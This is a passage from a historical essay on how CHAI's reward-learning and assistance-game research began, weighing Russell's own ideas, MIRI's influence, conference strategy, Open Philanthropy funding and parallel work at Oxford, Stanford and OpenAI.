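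Critch has since applied shared decision-making outside AI. He designed a system that combines the judgements of several recommenders to distribute donations for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports charities.

Other researchers have continued the work on programs that read each other's code. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, Napel and Müller pointed out that earlier models usually rely on discrete choices or symbolic rules, which are a poor fit for modern learning systems. In their version, each player chooses a list of numerical parameters, and its behaviour can depend on every player's parameters. They established basic conditions under which such games have an equilibrium.

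## Competing accounts of where the ideas came from

People involved in CHAI's early work and outside observers disagree about what started it. Some point to an idea Russell had in Paris, some to questions MIRI and Bostrom had been asking for years, and some to the money effective altruists put into the field.

### An idea on the Paris Metro

Russell told de Quetteville in *Will AI rule the world?* that he was riding the Paris Metro and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it struck him that AI's purpose, if it had one, was to improve the quality of human experience. But an AI system does not know what makes an experience good. He found this an interesting way to think about AI and set it aside for later. *AI and Uncertainty* dates the journey to a winter evening in 2014, when he was on sabbatical and on his way to rehearse the piece with a choir.

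Russell later based a new definition on this idea. AI researchers had called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives. He proposed calling machines beneficial to the extent that their actions could be expected to achieve human objectives.

The story of Russell's flash of inspiration on a train was told years later, in an article about a book, but Hadfield-Menell's account gives it some support. He told Perry (2019), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, that the work on CIRL went back to the start of the second year of his PhD, when his adviser returned from a year's sabbatical and suggested that they change their research direction entirely. That was in autumn 2014. He had three advisers and did not say which one he meant, but the sabbatical fits Russell and would put the train journey early in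 the same year. In February 2014, months before the suggested change of direction, Russell also told GiveWell that research on AI risk lacked a technical framework.

Russell worried about the consequences of successful AI long before the idea behind the center's reward-learning research emerged. TIME's *Stuart Russell* dates his preoccupation with the question "What if we succeed?" to the early 2010s, but Russell told Quanta Magazine that the 1994 edition of his textbook already had a section with nearly the same title. He wrote it because AI researchers did not seem to be thinking much about the question.

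His habit of questioning the field's goals is older still. While working on his thesis in the 1980s, he concluded that nobody could compute a perfectly rational decision, because it would require planning over the entire future. He saw little sense in defining AI as the pursuit of something impossible. In 2014 he was revising the definition again. Hadfield-Menell came to see CIRL as a revision of this kind too. He told Perry that AI researchers had borrowed their idea of rationality from economics, where a rational agent pursues its own goals well. CIRL instead concerns what it would mean for a person and a robot, taken together, to act rationally.

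All this suggests that Russell's own ideas drove his programme, but in the same Quanta interview he credited "the community" with gradually refining the arguments about the danger of AI. The argument he found most convincing was about a system that is very good at pursuing a slightly wrong objective, which he illustrated with Bostrom's paperclip example.

Brian Christian, who writes about computing for general readers, told the story at book length in *The Alignment Problem*. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) lists sixteen CHAI researchers whose work appears in the book, including seven of the nineteen early recruits. Christian is well informed but close to the group. He had been a CHAI affiliate since early 2017 and regularly attended its seminars, and he had written an earlier book with Griffiths. Russell, Shah and Rachel Freedman gave him detailed technical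 comments on *The Alignment Problem*.

In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian traced the technical work from Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator to a helicopter at Stanford, and then to a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind. The helicopter's program observed a human pilot attempting stunts by radio control, inferred what the pilot was trying to do, and then flew the stunts better than the pilot could. Christian also said that when he began his book in 2016, the thought experiments of 2013 and 2014 were turning into real problems with a research agenda. In his account, the methods came from robotics, and much of the alarm came from books like Bostrom's.

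### What MIRI claimed

Readers of LessWrong noticed how close Russell's views had come to MIRI's and wondered whether MIRI had influenced him. In the discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, some answered by citing his textbook. Its third edition, published in 2009, explains an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep improving their own designs, cites a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, and mentions "friendly AI", which was then MIRI's name for the goal of its work.

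MIRI's arguments were in Russell's own textbook about five years before he had his idea on the Metro, so he knew of them. But a textbook covers many ideas that its authors do not share, and his co-author Norvig may have written the passage. One reader thought MIRI deserved praise even if Russell had reached his view alone, because MIRI had held it before it was respectable. That argument is about who came first, and would hold even if MIRI had not influenced Russell.

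The word "alignment" seems to have gone the other way, from Russell to MIRI. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a member of MIRI's staff recalls that Russell suggested it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. MIRI kept "alignment" but dropped "value" because it did not want people to think that learning human values was the whole problem, which it thought also included methods such as limiting what a machine can do. By 2016 MIRI was using the longer phrase again. It announced that half its team, including Critch, who was at CHAI a year later, would spend most of their time on "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems".

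MIRI has described its own role modestly. In a strategy update, it wrote that from 2013 it had tried to get the young field outside MIRI off to a good start, but it did not think the attempt had gone well. In its view, most of the field's work either was on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties" or assumed those difficulties away.

This verdict covers the whole field and does not mention CHAI, but it resembles Carey's and Yudkowsky's objections to the off-switch game. If CHAI was putting MIRI's questions into academic form, as Russell acknowledged for the off switch, MIRI evidently thought that this form left out what mattered most.

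### Writing for reviewers

CHAI deliberately sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics. In CHAI's 2020 report, Russell explained that solutions are irrelevant if everyone ignores them. He wanted the new model of AI to become the normal one rather than remain inside "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community".

He had reason to worry about being ignored. David Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

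Hadfield-Menell's remark about peer review gives some idea of what was lost under the policy. Filan had asked him about the limits on how well people can deliberately communicate their goals to a machine, and said he had not found this in the CIRL paper. Hadfield-Menell answered that it was part of the motivation, but that nobody could have got that kind of thing through peer review in 2015. He saw the people building ever more advanced systems as the human player in an assistance game with many people and changing goals, in which nobody has full information. In his view, the main limits come from human thinking, because people can say only so much about what they want and designers cannot choose how people behave.

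The published game leaves out the limits that interested Hadfield-Menell most. He told Perry that the paper's θ, which stands for what the human wants, was not really what people mean by preferences. It was closer to what philosophers call welfare, or to a record of what someone would like the system to do. He had chosen a related problem where he could make technical progress, hoping the lessons would carry over. He also said he had since had "incredible difficulty" explaining the paper's purpose, which someone reading it as a contribution to robotics would have been unlikely to guess.

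The remark is limited evidence because it was a guess about reviewers, made six years later. The paper they accepted opens with Wiener's warning and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so mentioning dangerous machines did not prevent its acceptance. The paper does leave out the longer and more speculative argument for why this game was the right one to study.

Some of the loss was also useful. The published game has few parts, so Carey could change one and calculate what went wrong, which would have been hard with an essay on the limits of communication. Hadfield-Menell now wants to restore the missing part by modelling a person who has to decide how hard to think before she acts. A robot would then sometimes have to persuade her that thinking about the question was worth her time.

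The policy gained CHAI an audience. Judea Pearl wrote that *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book for general readers, had made him "a convert", and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander thought Bostrom had written an openly weird book, whereas Russell made the same risk sound normal. He wondered whether this was skill, or whether Russell was describing how he had come to his view without the rationalists' more eccentric intellectual ancestors. Russell also put most of CHAI's technical results into the 2020 edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use, and MIRI had no comparable way to reach students.

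It is harder to tell whether readers changed their research. CHAI reported that a little over half of the participants in its 2020 workshop had significantly changed their work as a result. But these were self-reports, and CHAI had selected the participants largely on the recommendation of earlier ones.

By then CHAI also wanted to be more open. The 2020 report lists being frank about reducing risk, in published papers as well as in talks, as one way to make the subject legitimate. According to Hadfield-Menell, he and his CIRL coauthors had felt unable to be that frank, so the early papers may have helped make it possible for researchers to say more in later ones.

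### What the money changed

The argument that money was the main cause is strongest for the founding of the centre itself. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder that would consider giving the centre substantial support in the near future. It had discussed a grant with Russell several times before, but talks about a centre became concrete only after it made AI risk a major priority for 2016. Without that decision, CHAI would probably not have opened in 2016.

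Academics also influenced funders. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial, and Elon Musk, who signed it, contributed money for such research. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for the money. This suggests that many academics were willing to work on the subject once there was funding, and few of them can have come from MIRI's circle.

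Critics of the funding have looked mostly at the field as a whole. *What just happened?*, a forum essay, dates alignment's turn towards pragmatic and empirical work to the period when OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active. It treats *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an early step in that turn. It complains more broadly that "alignment research" no longer has any widely shared meaning under which it is robustly good for the world.

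Christian agreed with the critic about the paper's effect, but he admired the paper and saw that effect as progress. He told Wiblin that it had shown how abstract worries about AI could become ordinary machine learning problems that researchers could start on at once.

The charge is a weak explanation of CHAI's early results. The timing is suggestive, but deep learning was advancing quickly in the same years and would have drawn researchers towards experiments anyway. CHAI's best-known early papers are theory about idealised agents, which a funder who wanted pragmatism is unlikely to have requested. Russell had also described the method behind CIRL before Open Philanthropy funded the centre.

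A funder can steer a field by choosing whom to fund, without telling anyone what to write. Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI was far larger than its grant to MIRI, so CHAI could support a group of doctoral students working on Russell's version of the problem, while MIRI relied on a small staff and summer visitors to work on its own. This difference could have shaped the field considerably even if it changed nothing in CHAI's papers. Open Philanthropy would presumably defend it by citing its unfavourable review of MIRI's results.

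### A view from inside CHAI

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who came to CHAI from philosophy, sociology and political theory, co-wrote two papers that examine AI safety as a community with its own history. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces the community to a long-standing fear of a "technological singularity" and to the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. It also notes the endorsements by Russell and Bostrom, and the interest of philanthropists and research centres concerned with long-term existential risk.

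The companion paper, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), credits AI safety with changing the aim of AI research from merely optimal systems to what Russell calls "provably beneficial" ones. It also describes the community's interest in society as narrow. Apart from its discussions of policy, ethics and forecasting, AI safety considered the social setting of a technology mainly to evaluate catastrophes that might threaten humanity's survival, a scale on which engineers seldom work.

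The critic of pragmatism complains in the forum essay that alignment research has come too close to ordinary machine learning. Gilbert and his co-authors had nearly the opposite objection, that AI safety was too far from the ordinary problems of technology in society.

Their description fits the community's stated purpose better than it fits CHAI's output. The conference papers use examples such as lava, soup, vases and cheap flights, and contain very little about extinction. Some of CHAI's roboticists worked on the kind of problem Gilbert wanted studied more, such as how human drivers and automated cars share a road. But the objection does apply to the models. An assistance game describes what one person wants from one machine, and even Critch's version, which has two owners, doesn't specify who gets to be an owner.

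Christian had noticed the same division. When he began his book, he suspected that long-term safety and present-day fairness were one project, since researchers in both areas try to make machine learning systems do what people want. Only about half of the people he asked agreed.

### Similar work elsewhere

If CHAI's mix of people was necessary for its results, groups without that mix should have had trouble doing similar work. Two projects from the same years allow a rough comparison.

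In December 2015, six months before the CIRL paper appeared, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman posted *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Evans was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the other two were at Stanford. They wanted to infer what people like from choices distorted by false beliefs or temptation. In one of their examples, a man sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in, though he would have taken a longer route if he had known his own weakness.

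Their model of temptation was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's pull falls steeply over the first few hours of delay and more slowly after that. It can explain the owner who drinks coffee late in the evening and regrets it at three in the morning. Suppose the coffee is worth 10, the bad night costs 15, and she divides anything *t* hours away by 1 + 0.2*t*:

| When she decides | Coffee at 10 p.m. | Bad night at 3 a.m. | Total |
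|---|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. | 10/4 = 2.5 | −15/5 = −3 | −0.5 |
| 10 p.m. | 10/1 = 10 | −15/2 = −7.5 | +2.5 |

Suppose a woman puts a tin of treats on a high shelf in the morning and climbs up to get it at night. If she discounted every hour by the same percentage, she would not change her mind. A robot that models hyperbolic discounting can treat the reversal as a sign of temptation, while one that assumes noisy rationality can only attribute it to chance. Evans and his co-authors found that human volunteers shown the same choices also explained them by systematic failings like this.

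The problem extends beyond coffee. Christian told Wiblin about someone with an alcohol addiction whose phone had apparently learned that pictures of alcohol held their attention.

This work used realistic models of people in reward learning before CHAI produced anything comparable. The programmer had to specify each kind of bias in advance, a step Shah later tried to remove. Like these two men, two of Shah's simulated demonstrators differed in whether they foresaw their own temptation.

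The Oxford and Stanford group did not depend on CHAI, but it also combined different backgrounds. It brought together researchers from an institute concerned with existential risk and cognitive scientists from a university, and Goodman had already worked with Griffiths on the theory of teaching. The group soon developed ties to CHAI. Stuhlmüller spoke at CHAI's seminar, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Value alignment problem* describes a project led jointly by teams from CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

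The other project had far more practical effect. Christian singled out *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, as a key link between the helicopter and modern alignment work. The paper deals with tasks that a person can neither perform nor describe, but would recognise. The standard example is a backflip by a simulated robot. At first the robot wriggles at random. A person watches two short clips and picks the one that looks slightly more like a backflip. The program adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit her answer, practises using the new estimate, and shows her two more clips. After about 900 comparisons, which take roughly an hour, the robot lands backflips.

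The program infers a reward from a person's choices between pairs of clips by modeling her as noisily rational, with β set to 1. It values each clip by adding up the estimated reward over its length. If clip A's total is higher by 1, the program predicts a 73% chance that she will choose A. If she chooses B, the program narrows the gap between its estimates. The formula predates CHAI, so OpenAI could use it without CHAI's help.

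Christiano's background complicates the comparison because it resembled Critch's. He finished a PhD in learning theory at Berkeley in 2017, and Filan introduced him as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute who had gone from his PhD to alignment research at OpenAI. He had also written with Yudkowsky and others about programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. However, he never joined CHAI, and his co-authors were mostly machine learning researchers at two companies.

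Neither project depended on CHAI, but both involved people who moved between universities and groups worried about AI risk. To find a case without such people, one has to go back to the helicopter that Abbeel and his Stanford colleagues flew years before there was much of an AI safety community. They inferred a pilot's intentions from imperfect behaviour, which is the technical core of reward learning, and the work did not require any fear of superintelligence.

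None of the three dealt with whether a machine should let people stop it. The backflip program always trains on its latest estimate of the reward. It improves because people keep answering its questions, but it has no reason of its own to defer to them. Whether a machine should let people stop it is the central question of the off-switch game, the CHAI result for which MIRI's influence is best documented.
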